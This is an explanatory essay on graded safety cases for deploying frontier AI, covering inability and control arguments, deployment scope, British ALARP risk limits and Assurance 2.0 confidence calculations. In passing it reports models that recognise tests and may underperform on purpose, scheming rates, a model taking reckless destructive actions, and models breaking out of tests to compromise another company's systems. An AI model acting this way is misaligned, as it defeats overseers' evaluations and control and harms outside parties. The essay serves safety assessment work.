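# Graded safety cases for deploying partially understood AI models

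## What a safety case is and what about it can be graded

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil installations write safety cases to get a regulator's permission to operate. Since 2024, researchers, governments and a few developers have tried to apply the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Because a safety case usually informs a decision about whether to go ahead, it tends to conclude simply that the system is safe enough. Some people would prefer that safety cases for AI models conclude with a degree of assurance that allows some uses but not others, because the evidence about these models has large gaps and a model can be deployed in very different ways, from a sealed research server to a free download.

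### The parts, and a small example

Typically the developer writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes what the document has to contain. It needs a top-level claim about safety, sub-claims that together imply it, and evidence for the sub-claims. It also needs an argument that explains why the evidence supports the sub-claims and why they imply the top-level claim. The developer also states the setting in which the case holds: who can access the system, with which safeguards, and for how long. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. A record of good practice is not enough, so even a developer that has run the best available tests has to explain why the results mean that the system is safe enough.

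Suppose a developer wants to release a modest chat model and believes it is too weak to help with serious cyberattacks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) covers this situation. A simplified version of its template might look as follows, with each part listed beside a defeater, which is a specific doubt that would undermine that part if upheld.

| Part | In the example | A possible defeater |
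| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting | Anyone may use the model through the developer's website for one year; the weights (the files that make up the model) stay on its servers | Someone steals the weights |
| Top-level claim | In that setting the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The sub-claims leave out a kind of attack |
| Sub-claim about attackers | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of an apprentice at finding or exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the developer may have studied the wrong ones |
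| Sub-claim about tasks | A model that fails the practice tasks would also fail to help with the real attack | Under commercial pressure, the testers chose tasks that the model does badly |
| Sub-claim about effort | The testers drew out the model's best performance | Attackers have better training data, or the model underperformed on purpose |
| Evidence | Scores below an apprentice's on two sets of tasks, expert opinion, an outside review of the transcripts | Someone ran or read the tests wrongly |

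The practice tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must find a hidden string of characters in a prepared system. Goemans and colleagues deliberately start with the easiest harmful scenarios because they reason that a model that cannot help a beginner with a basic attack is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of reasoning an inability argument. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists the ways in which users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe if nobody restricted the model. The team then designs proxy tasks, safe stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the dangerous tasks. Developers train the model on human demonstrations of the proxy tasks, and it still fails. This rules out reluctance or poor prompting, provided that such training reliably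 brings out hidden ability, and Clymer and colleagues concede that researchers do not understand well when it does. The model must also stay incapable for the whole period of deployment, even as people modify it, and the red team must be roughly as good as real attackers at finding strategies. This last premise is the hardest to establish, because outsiders keep inventing better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of safety, in which the developer also tests easier versions of the tasks and shows that the model fails well below the dangerous level.

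Nobody can write proxy tasks for attacks unlike any yet known, so Goemans and colleagues rely instead on monitoring after release, a plan for revising the safety case and a procedure for taking the model offline. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the template links this evidence directly to the claim without an argument connecting them. The objection seems right. Monitoring might show that a developer would notice a new kind of attack, but someone still has to argue that the developer would notice in time, and Goemans and colleagues themselves list slow detection among their defeaters.

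The example fits fewer models than it did in 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The developer of such a model cannot make an inability argument about cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues had expected this. They rated tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but thought they would extend poorly to more powerful systems, and they named three kinds of argument that could replace inability arguments. A control argument rests on safeguards that stop a capable model from doing harm. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would behave well even where it could do harm. A deference argument relies on the judgement of another AI system that people have reason to trust.

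### Where the method came from

Feakins and colleagues trace the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because the rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of their own systems comprehensively. Safety cases make companies responsible for that assessment, and their use spread to defence, aerospace, software and self-driving cars. Hard evidence that they reduce harm is scarce, though most practitioners think they work.

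Clymer and colleagues applied the idea to catastrophic AI risk in March 2024. They define a safety case as a rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe over a set deployment window, with an estimated probability below some threshold, such as 0.1%. Later that year, Buhl and colleagues proposed how companies and regulators could use such documents. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, made safety cases a research programme. It planned to publish sketches, which are detailed arguments for particular safety methods with guesses in place of missing results, and warned against expecting the 2024 sketches to be high-confidence. Progress since then has been modest. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI still calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can easily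 become as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think AI safety cases have dropped an essential part of the original method. In the industries where the method developed, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. They consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and the tests before release are only one step. Much of the AI literature instead starts from a finished model and reports that nobody could find a serious fault in it. The criticism is fair, but part of the difference comes from the technology because, unlike an engine's designers, the developers of a large AI model mostly don't know what each part is for.

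### Why current models are only partially understood

Developers train a model on vast amounts of data and learn what it can do largely by trying it out, but tests can only sample its behaviour. Clymer and colleagues worry about "black swans", rare inputs that make a model misbehave catastrophically. If one input in a million has that effect, ten thousand tests drawn at random have about a 1% chance of including one, while ten million uses would include about ten. The real risk may be higher, because users do not choose their inputs at random. Some search for inputs that break the model, and together they may search harder than the testers did.

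A developer could make up for thin sampling by understanding the mechanism, just as an engineer can calculate the load on a bridge without driving every possible lorry across it. Interpretability research seeks this understanding by studying what goes on inside a model. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues wrote that even the developers lacked a mechanistic understanding of their systems. By 2026, interpretability had at least become part of the assessments. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the report published with a new model), Anthropic notes that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This finding is useful for understanding conduct that testers have already caught, but it can't be used to reliably predict when the model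 will next do something similar.

The other gap concerns the tests themselves. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, and a model that can tell might behave better than usual or hide what it can do. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by showing twelve models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asking in various wordings which were which. The answers were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study each scored higher than the same company's older ones. Several stronger models have come out since.

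Because Li and colleagues asked the models directly, they treat their result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, and even that assumes the models answered honestly. Their real-use transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. Transcripts in which a model says unprompted that it is probably in a test give a lower limit, since a model can notice without saying so. That lower limit has been rising. Anthropic found spoken awareness significantly higher in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, and its card for Mythos 5 describes rates of awareness that are "significant, and not always verbalized". How often a model silently recognises a test, and how often it then acts differently, could fall anywhere in a wide range. Li and colleagues conclude that any safety case based on easily recognisable tests has to allow for the possibility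 that the model behaves differently in real use.

Their data bear on the small example because they include Cybench, the public set of capture-the-flag exercises from which Goemans and colleagues suggest drawing practice tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled Cybench transcripts as tests at least 95% of the time under one wording of the question and 60% of the time under another. Recognizing a test does not by itself invalidate a low score, since capture-the-flag tasks are obviously exercises. But it removes one obstacle to deliberate underperformance, which Goemans and colleagues thought very unlikely in the models of 2024.

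### The ladder of deployment scope

How much this lack of understanding matters depends on what people do with the model. Its deployment scope covers who may use it, for what, with which tools and permissions, at what volume, and whether the developer can reverse the release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Dividing external deployment further gives a scale of five levels.

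The lowest level is research use, where a few specialists study the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes models that broke out during internal tests and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. The second level is staff use, where the developer's own employees use the model in their work. The third adds outside users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. The fourth is general access, where anyone can open an account, but the developer can still filter requests, watch for abuse and switch the model off. The highest level is open weights, which anyone can download, alter and pass on.

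Anthropic has used two of these rungs at once. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 initially went to selected partners, while ordinary subscribers got Claude Fable 5. The LessWrong commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that in the next version the two were the same model, except that Fable ran with added classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content.

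The rungs are not evenly spaced, because a developer can reverse any release up to general access but cannot take back open weights. This is why Goemans and colleagues think an open release may call for more foresight about future risks. The order of the rungs fits the risk of misuse fairly well, because each step gives access to more people, whom the developer knows less about. It is a poor guide to the risk of misconduct by the model itself, because a model that helps staff with research inside the company may have access to code and servers that no member of the public could give it. The rung alone therefore does not fully describe a deployment setting.

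### Claim strength, confidence and scope

A "graded" safety case may refer to any of three things that come in degrees. The first is claim strength, which is how much the top-level claim asserts. In the small example, the developer could claim that the model cannot help anyone with any cyberattack. A weaker claim is that it cannot lift a non-expert to apprentice level against critical infrastructure, and a still weaker one is that at most one use in a million leads to serious harm. The test scores bear directly on the claim about non-experts, but they leave the broadest claim almost unsupported because nobody tested how much the model helps a skilled attacker.

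A claim's strength also depends on any number it contains. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event that kills a thousand or more people. A developer could include that threshold in its top-level claim while being barely more than 50% confident that the claim is true. Goemans and colleagues kept numbers out of their top-level claim because, they say, nobody can yet reliably connect test results to such a threshold.

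Confidence is how likely the claim is to be true, given the argument and evidence. It can change while the wording of the claim stays the same. Suppose the developer first relies on experts' guesses about how an apprentice would score, then recruits apprentices and measures their scores. Confidence in the sub-claim about attackers should rise. If the testers then find that the model treats every exercise as a test, confidence should fall again, even though the scores have not changed. The template has no place to record this. Goemans and colleagues point out that its claims are binary and suggest attaching a probability to each.

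A change in confidence can look like a change in the claim. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk due to misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It said it did so because it had become less certain, after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A reader who saw only the two labels could not tell whether Anthropic had found more risk or had become less sure of its assessment.

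Finally, the scope of a deployment changes what the developer has to prove. If only a handful of known security firms may use the example model, the developer no longer has to worry much about non-expert attackers, but it must show that the firms will keep their accounts to themselves. If it publishes the weights, it loses the monitoring and the off switch it relied on for novel attacks. It must also argue that, for as long as copies exist, nobody will be able to raise the model to the dangerous level through further training. In theory, an inability argument should not depend on scope, because Clymer and colleagues frame it around a model without any restrictions, but its premise about later modification is far easier to defend if the developer can keep re-testing the model and withdraw it. Control arguments depend completely on scope, since anyone who holds the weights can run the model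 with the safeguards removed.

With the same evidence, a developer can be more confident in a safety case that claims less or covers a release to fewer people. People disagree about which of these trade-offs a regulator or company board should accept. Some think every deployment must meet the same high standard. Others want the safety case to state how confident its authors are in the top-level claim, so that decision-makers can weigh the remaining doubt. Others think weaker evidence can be enough for a narrower deployment, with access widening as better evidence comes in. Still others want developers who cannot show that a model is safe to publish their best estimate of the risk instead of claiming safety.

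## The view that every deployment must meet one high standard

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is a prominent advocate of a single high standard. In a statement to the US Senate, he argued that developers should have to prove to regulators that a system is safe before they release it. On this view, regulators would either accept or reject a safety case, and partial evidence of safety would not justify a limited release.

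### Why a yes or a no

A safety case informs a yes-or-no decision, because a company either opens a model to customers or doesn't. If the safety case ends with "moderate assurance", someone still has to decide whether moderate is enough, and that person often works for the company that wants to launch. Advocates of a fixed standard would rather decide how much assurance is enough before anyone has a financial stake in a particular model. This is a good reason to set standards in advance, but not a reason to have only one. As Buhl and colleagues note, deployment comes in many types and degrees. A developer therefore faces a separate yes-or-no decision about each, and a regulator could set a different standard for each.

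Supporters of one high standard for every deployment point to the size of the possible harms. Suppose that each new model has a 90% chance of causing no catastrophe, which many people would call moderate assurance. If the risks are independent, a company that releases ten such models has about a 65% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. At 99.9% per model, the chance falls to about 1%. Most manufacturers can learn from a first accident and fix the fault, but nobody can recall published weights or undo a pandemic that a model might help cause.

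David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026 over the company's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. He wrote in The Atlantic that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow larger as systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Robinson wants AI companies to copy nuclear plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from leading to disaster, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

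A single fixed standard is also harder to weaken under pressure. On a graded scale, a team can move a model from "high" to "moderate" without anyone having to call it unsafe, and can do the same with the next model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports an example of such pressure. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak security months before the company's models broke out of their tests, and the executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

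The episode does not involve a graded safety case, and executives who ignore a warning can also ignore a fixed rule or write exceptions into it. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Still, a failed test is awkward to explain away. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved a launch of Astra in the week of Robinson's resignation, after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

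Russell suggests a specific bar in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). He reasons that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. The article also includes guesses by technology executives, such as 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai. Spread over a century, 10% is roughly 0.1% a year, which would produce Russell's ratio. But these guesses cover AI as a whole, including systems not yet built, so they are weak evidence of whether a particular model would pass.

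The figures vary between accounts. In the journalist Koch's account of the same argument, the accepted yearly risk of a meltdown is one in a million, ten times higher than the figure above. Russell told NDTV that governments should set a separate acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. His standard is still uniform in that every developer would have to prove its system is below the relevant limit before release.

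### Tolerable risk in British safety law

British regulators have long set such limits. In 1949 the Court of Appeal ruled in Edwards v National Coal Board that an owner who must make a workplace as safe as is "reasonably practicable" has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, expects companies to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Inspectors apply this test when they assess safety cases for hazardous installations, as HSE's *HID’s approach to ‘as low as reasonably practicable’ (ALARP) decisions* (2025) sets out.

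The ALARP test favours safety. Suppose a valve costs £2 million and prevents harm worth £1 million. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it, but under ALARP the operator must fit the valve unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The larger the initial risk, the greater the disproportion needed to justify leaving the valve out. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says that spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is clearly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is clearly justified.

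ALARP applies between two limits. HSE's 2001 document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions and suggests boundaries for an individual's yearly risk of death.

| Region | Yearly risk of death | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | The activity stops, whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
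| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The operator assesses the risk properly, reduces it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The regulator usually asks for nothing more, though the operator must still take any reasonably practicable precaution |

HSE adds a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. A single major industrial site should not have more than a one-in-5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more. The figure goes back to the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

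HSE describes these numbers as guidelines to be used with common sense, and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate in British construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. Most of the practical effort goes into the middle region, where the operator has to keep looking for further precautions. The inspector may give a single yes at the end, but what the operator must do to get it depends on how large the risk is. Britain's standard therefore already includes a grade between safe and unsafe, although it appears binary.

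That middle region is of limited help to someone who wants to release a model on moderate evidence, because it grades the size of a risk rather than confidence in the estimate. To place an activity there, the operator has to assess the risk using the best scientific evidence available, or the best scientific advice where evidence is lacking. Where uncertainty calls for precaution, HSE may give more attention to the severity of the consequences than to their likelihood. A plant with a well-measured risk of one in 50,000 belongs in the middle region, but an operator's moderate confidence isn't enough to place a plant there if its risk might be anything from one in a hundred to one in a billion.

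A short trial does not excuse weaker precautions either. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, HSE expects the guard to be there even if people use the machine only briefly. For a new technology with no established good practice, HSE wants companies to follow existing practice as far as it applies, and then presumes that they should take any further precaution they can find.

The numerical limits transfer badly to AI. HSE says that its limit for multiple deaths applies directly only to major industrial installations. If that limit were scaled in proportion to the number of deaths, the highest tolerable annual chance would be one in 100,000 for an accident that killed a thousand people and about one in 800 billion for one that killed all eight billion. The threshold that Buhl and colleagues give as an example for a thousand deaths is a hundred times stricter, while Russell's range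 for extinction is 800 to 8,000 times looser. Other British industries adopted the approach that HSE had developed for nuclear power but not exactly the same limits, and an AI regulator would also have to choose its own. The principles look stable, since HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidance but doesn't intend to change the underlying framework.

### Safety argued from the design onwards

Setting a limit on risk leaves open what evidence could show that a model falls below it. Feakins and colleagues object to safety cases that start from a finished model, and argue that the evidence has to begin with the design. They want managers to ask, before anyone builds a new architecture, whether better performance is worth it if the model's written reasoning becomes harder to follow. They also object to separate safety cases for separate stages of training, because decisions at one stage affect the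 others.

Their example about weapons shows how this might work. A model can learn about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its training data, which are too vast for the developer to remove every trace of this material. So the developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Some requests still get through, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. The safety case records each step, along with what the company did after release.

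A record like this shows a reviewer what the developer considered and when, but it can't establish that the remaining risk is small. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used deliberative alignment to cut scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend) from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the scheming that remains. But those rates come from tests, and a model that recognises tests may scheme less in them than elsewhere.

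They are also hard to apply to the worst outcomes. Engineers usually measure a risk by combining its probability with its severity, and Feakins and colleagues observe that human extinction appears to have infinite severity, so even a negligible probability would make the risk infinite. They think ALARP eases the problem, because it lets a developer go ahead once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate. This doesn't seem to work. If the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to reducing the risk, and the developer would have to take every precaution, including never deploying the model. A usable standard for extinction needs a maximum acceptable probability, like Russell's.

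Nothing in the criticism by Feakins and colleagues requires a safety case to end in a yes or a no. They reject a suggestion by Clymer and colleagues to turn safety arguments into hard standards, because they value the flexibility of safety cases. They recommend looking at safety integrity levels, a graded scheme in which the size of a risk determines how much a safeguard must reduce it, though they acknowledge that engineers have long had reservations about such levels. They object to safety cases that are started late. Their criticism would apply to a yes-or-no safety case written in the week before launch, but not to a graded one begun at the first design meeting. It would also apply to a developer who tests a finished model, gets ambiguous results and settles for a lower grade, because the lower grade does not supply the missing evidence about how the company built the model.

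### OpenAI's rules for training runs

OpenAI has begun to ask for safety arguments before a model is finished. In the summer of 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. (Reinforcement learning is the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success.) In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company's largest planned training run would stay on hold until there was more evidence that the model behaved as intended. The precautions are expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches.

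*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* followed in September. In it, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A full safety case is still an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

The documentation must cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A member of another team then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer, as 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The chief scientist and senior leaders from research and safety review the result, and any of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If someone finds a new weakness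 that could invalidate the argument, such as a security flaw, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause every affected run.

The vetoes make each run a yes-or-no decision, although the argument behind that decision may fall well short of a full safety case. The guidelines partly address the complaint about lateness, but reinforcement learning comes after a model's initial training on text, too late for reviewers to question the architecture or the contents of that text. Everyone with a veto also works for OpenAI. According to 卜, auditors and internal oversight bodies should get enough access to check the documentation, but this would help outsiders only if the auditors are independent.

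### A bar that no frontier developer can reach

The main objection to a single high standard is that no developer can meet it with today's most capable models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, does not expect companies to reach high assurance, and simple statistics suggest they are far from it. If a developer runs *n* random tests and sees no failure, it can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Three million tests without a failure would therefore support a limit of one harm in a million uses, provided that the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. Supporting even the laxer end of Russell's range by observation alone would take about 300 million years without an extinction. Nuclear engineers instead establish low failure probabilities by calculating how pumps, valves and other parts might fail together, but developers cannot do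 this for a partially understood model.

A standard that developers cannot meet would keep useful models from people who would do no harm with them, and developers would lose the evidence that comes from ordinary use. HSE itself recognises that applying absolute limits on risk everywhere can push regulators into planning for unrealistic worst cases.

Defenders of a single high standard reply that developers who cannot meet it should not deploy. Safety law has precedents for this. In 1967 Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that turns easily from solid to vapour, because nobody could find a way they trusted to control exposure. A company also could not get permission to run a nuclear reactor by arguing that the risk was too difficult to calculate.

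For models that could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe, this reply is persuasive, because ignorance about a risk is not evidence that the risk is low, and the developer chose to build the model. The standard is also less demanding than it may seem, since the developer of a weak model can meet it by showing that the model is incapable of serious harm. The standard is harder to apply when only one company accepts it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the company's argument that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. OpenAI wants every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards at agreed thresholds before going further, but has not settled the exact thresholds. Competition is a reason to hold all developers to the high standard, but it does not make a lower standard safe.

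Declining to release a model also leaves the risk inside the company. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* reports that staff at both companies fear their new internal models are becoming too powerful to use safely. A standard for every deployment therefore has to cover research use, but it could become circular there, because developers would have to know a model is safe before running it and must run it to find out. British practice suggests a way to avoid this, because its limits apply to the risk from an activity. Running a poorly understood model on a sealed server could keep that risk below the limit, if the developer can show that the model will not get out.

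## The view that a safety case should state its confidence

A regulator who has set a limit on risk still has to decide how sure to be that a particular model falls below it. Most safety cases help little with this, because their top-level claims are unqualified, such as "deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) observe in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that developers can rarely make such a claim unequivocally, so whoever approves the deployment has to guess how likely it is to be true. They want developers to state in the safety case how confident they are in the claim, as a probability if possible.

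Google DeepMind did not state its confidence when it argued that its models were incapable of scheming. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company also gave no analysis of how much confidence each claim needed. The review recommends that reviewers ask a developer how confident it is in the top-level claim, or at least which parts of the argument it considers weakest. Ideally, reviewers would form their own view before reading the developer's answer.

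### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is one of the most developed methods for assessing confidence. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) introduces probabilities last, after the argument has passed three other checks.

The developer first makes sure that the sub-claims at every step of the argument guarantee the claim above them, because a step that is merely suggestive may have a gap that hides a safety flaw. A guarantee usually needs a side-claim, a condition under which the step holds. Suppose a developer claims that it would detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. It allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. The total is seven days only if each stage starts as soon as the previous one ends, so the developer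 has to state and defend that condition as a side-claim.

The developer also has to separate what the evidence records from what it means. During the Second World War, American analysts counted bullet holes in returning aircraft and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the engines had fewer holes because planes hit there were less likely to return, so the higher count in the fuselage did not show that it needed the armour.

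To judge how strongly evidence supports a claim, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several measures. One compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false:

log [ P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false) ]

This measure shows why evaluation awareness is so damaging to an inability argument. Suppose an incapable model would fail a set of hacking exercises 99% of the time. If a capable model would fail them only 1% of the time, failure is strong evidence of inability. But if a capable model would recognise the test and deliberately fail 90% of the time, the two probabilities are nearly equal, and failure provides almost no evidence of inability.

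The next step is to search for defeaters, which are doubts that any reviewer can raise about any part of the argument. Until someone resolves a doubt, the part it concerns and every claim that depends on that part, including the top-level claim, count as unsupported. The developer has to change the system or the argument if the doubt proves correct, and keeps a record of why if it proves mistaken. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method, presents this search as a defence against confirmation bias. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to take part for the same reason. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer, whose one-sidedness does little harm as long as there is also a prosecutor. They also cite an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch.

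Some doubts remain after the search. The developer may accept one as a residual doubt only if its likelihood, combined with its worst consequences, falls below a threshold. Small doubts can also add up. A developer might tolerate ten minor warnings from a program that checks code, but not a hundred. Google DeepMind described the defeaters it found as important but said that its safety case would hold in the near future. Its reviewers replied that nobody can accept the residual risks while defeaters remain unmitigated.

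Only an argument that has passed all these checks gets a probability. Experts estimate their confidence in each piece of evidence and each assumption, and a rule combines the estimates into a probability for the top-level claim. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the absolute values "carry little significance". They use the probabilities to compare arguments and to find where more evidence would help most.

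Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, what its hazards are and how its makers have dealt with them. They had in mind systems such as flight controls, and they treat AI separately. Nobody has that understanding of a frontier model. Developers can still use the method to organise their doubts, but if they applied its rules strictly, they would often have to stop before they could put a number on their confidence.

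### Probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

Barrett and colleagues compare confidence to a weather forecaster's track record, because it measures how reliable the argument is and is separate from any probability in the claim. A safety case can include either without the other. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out a safety case for a company it calls RobotCorp, with a target of 1 in 10,000 in the top-level claim. The target has no derivation and no confidence assessment, which the accompanying list of defeaters records as an open problem.

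The two numbers combine in a simple formula, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, take from nuclear engineering:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

Here R is the overall risk, P is confidence in the argument, R₁ is the risk if the argument is right and R₂ is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose a developer argues that the yearly chance of a serious accident is one in a million, and is 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the chance might be one in a hundred. The overall risk is then about one in 2,000, and almost all of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. Raising confidence to 97.5% would roughly halve the overall risk, while arguing for a chance of one in ten million with the same 95% confidence would barely change it.

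This is a strong reason to ask developers to state their confidence whenever a claim contains a very small probability. A developer that knows nothing about R₂ has to assume the worst, which is that an accident is certain if the argument fails. It would then need to be 99.9999% confident in the argument to keep the overall risk to two in a million.

### Seven components and 95% confidence

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the template by Goemans and colleagues for a model too weak to help with serious cyberattacks. They expanded the part about new kinds of attack, where the developer relies on monitoring and an off switch, into the seven-day claim described above. They made up probabilities to illustrate the method.

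| Sub-claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim about that evidence | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| The developer revises the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

The side-claim that there is no delay between the stages, at 80%, brings the number of components to seven. The "product" rule assumes the components are independent and multiplies their confidences, which gives 17%. The "sum of doubts" rule adds up the doubt in each component and subtracts the total from 100%. It does not assume independence, so it gives the lowest confidence consistent with the estimates. Here the doubts are 40, 20, 10, 10, 20, 30 and 20 points, which add up to 150, so the rule gives a confidence of zero.

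Barrett and colleagues then asked how much confidence each component would need for the seven-day claim to reach 95%. Under the sum of doubts, the seven components' doubts can total at most five percentage points, or about 0.71 each, so each component needs 99.29% confidence. Under the product rule, each needs the seventh root of 0.95, which is 99.27%. Seven components at 95% each would give the claim only 70% confidence by the product rule and 65% by the sum of doubts.

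A complete safety case has many more components, and with a hundred, each would need about 99.95% confidence. Barrett and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to reach even 99.3% for any of the claims in their example, because so much depends on people and institutions. One of their defeaters is evidence that companies under pressure do not follow shutdown procedures, and no test of the model could settle whether executives would switch off a profitable product within a day.

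Under both rules, every extra sub-claim with any doubt also lowers the result, so a thorough safety case scores worse than a careless one, and a developer can raise the score by deleting part of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, and their 2025 report provides different rules for different kinds of argument. For example, if the sub-claims cover separate hazards, assessors take an average weighted by each hazard's share of the total concern.

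The new rules still give a low figure for this example. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked it and concluded that the product rule is exactly right here, because each stage depends on the success of the one before. They got 22%, leaving out the side-claim about delays. The figure is therefore low because of the argument's structure and the made-up estimates, and a developer who wants a higher figure needs better evidence or a different plan.

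### A panel of language models

One way to get real estimates is the Delphi method, which companies often use. Experts give forecasts, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below ten percentage points. Copies whose answers changed little between rounds counted more toward the final figure.

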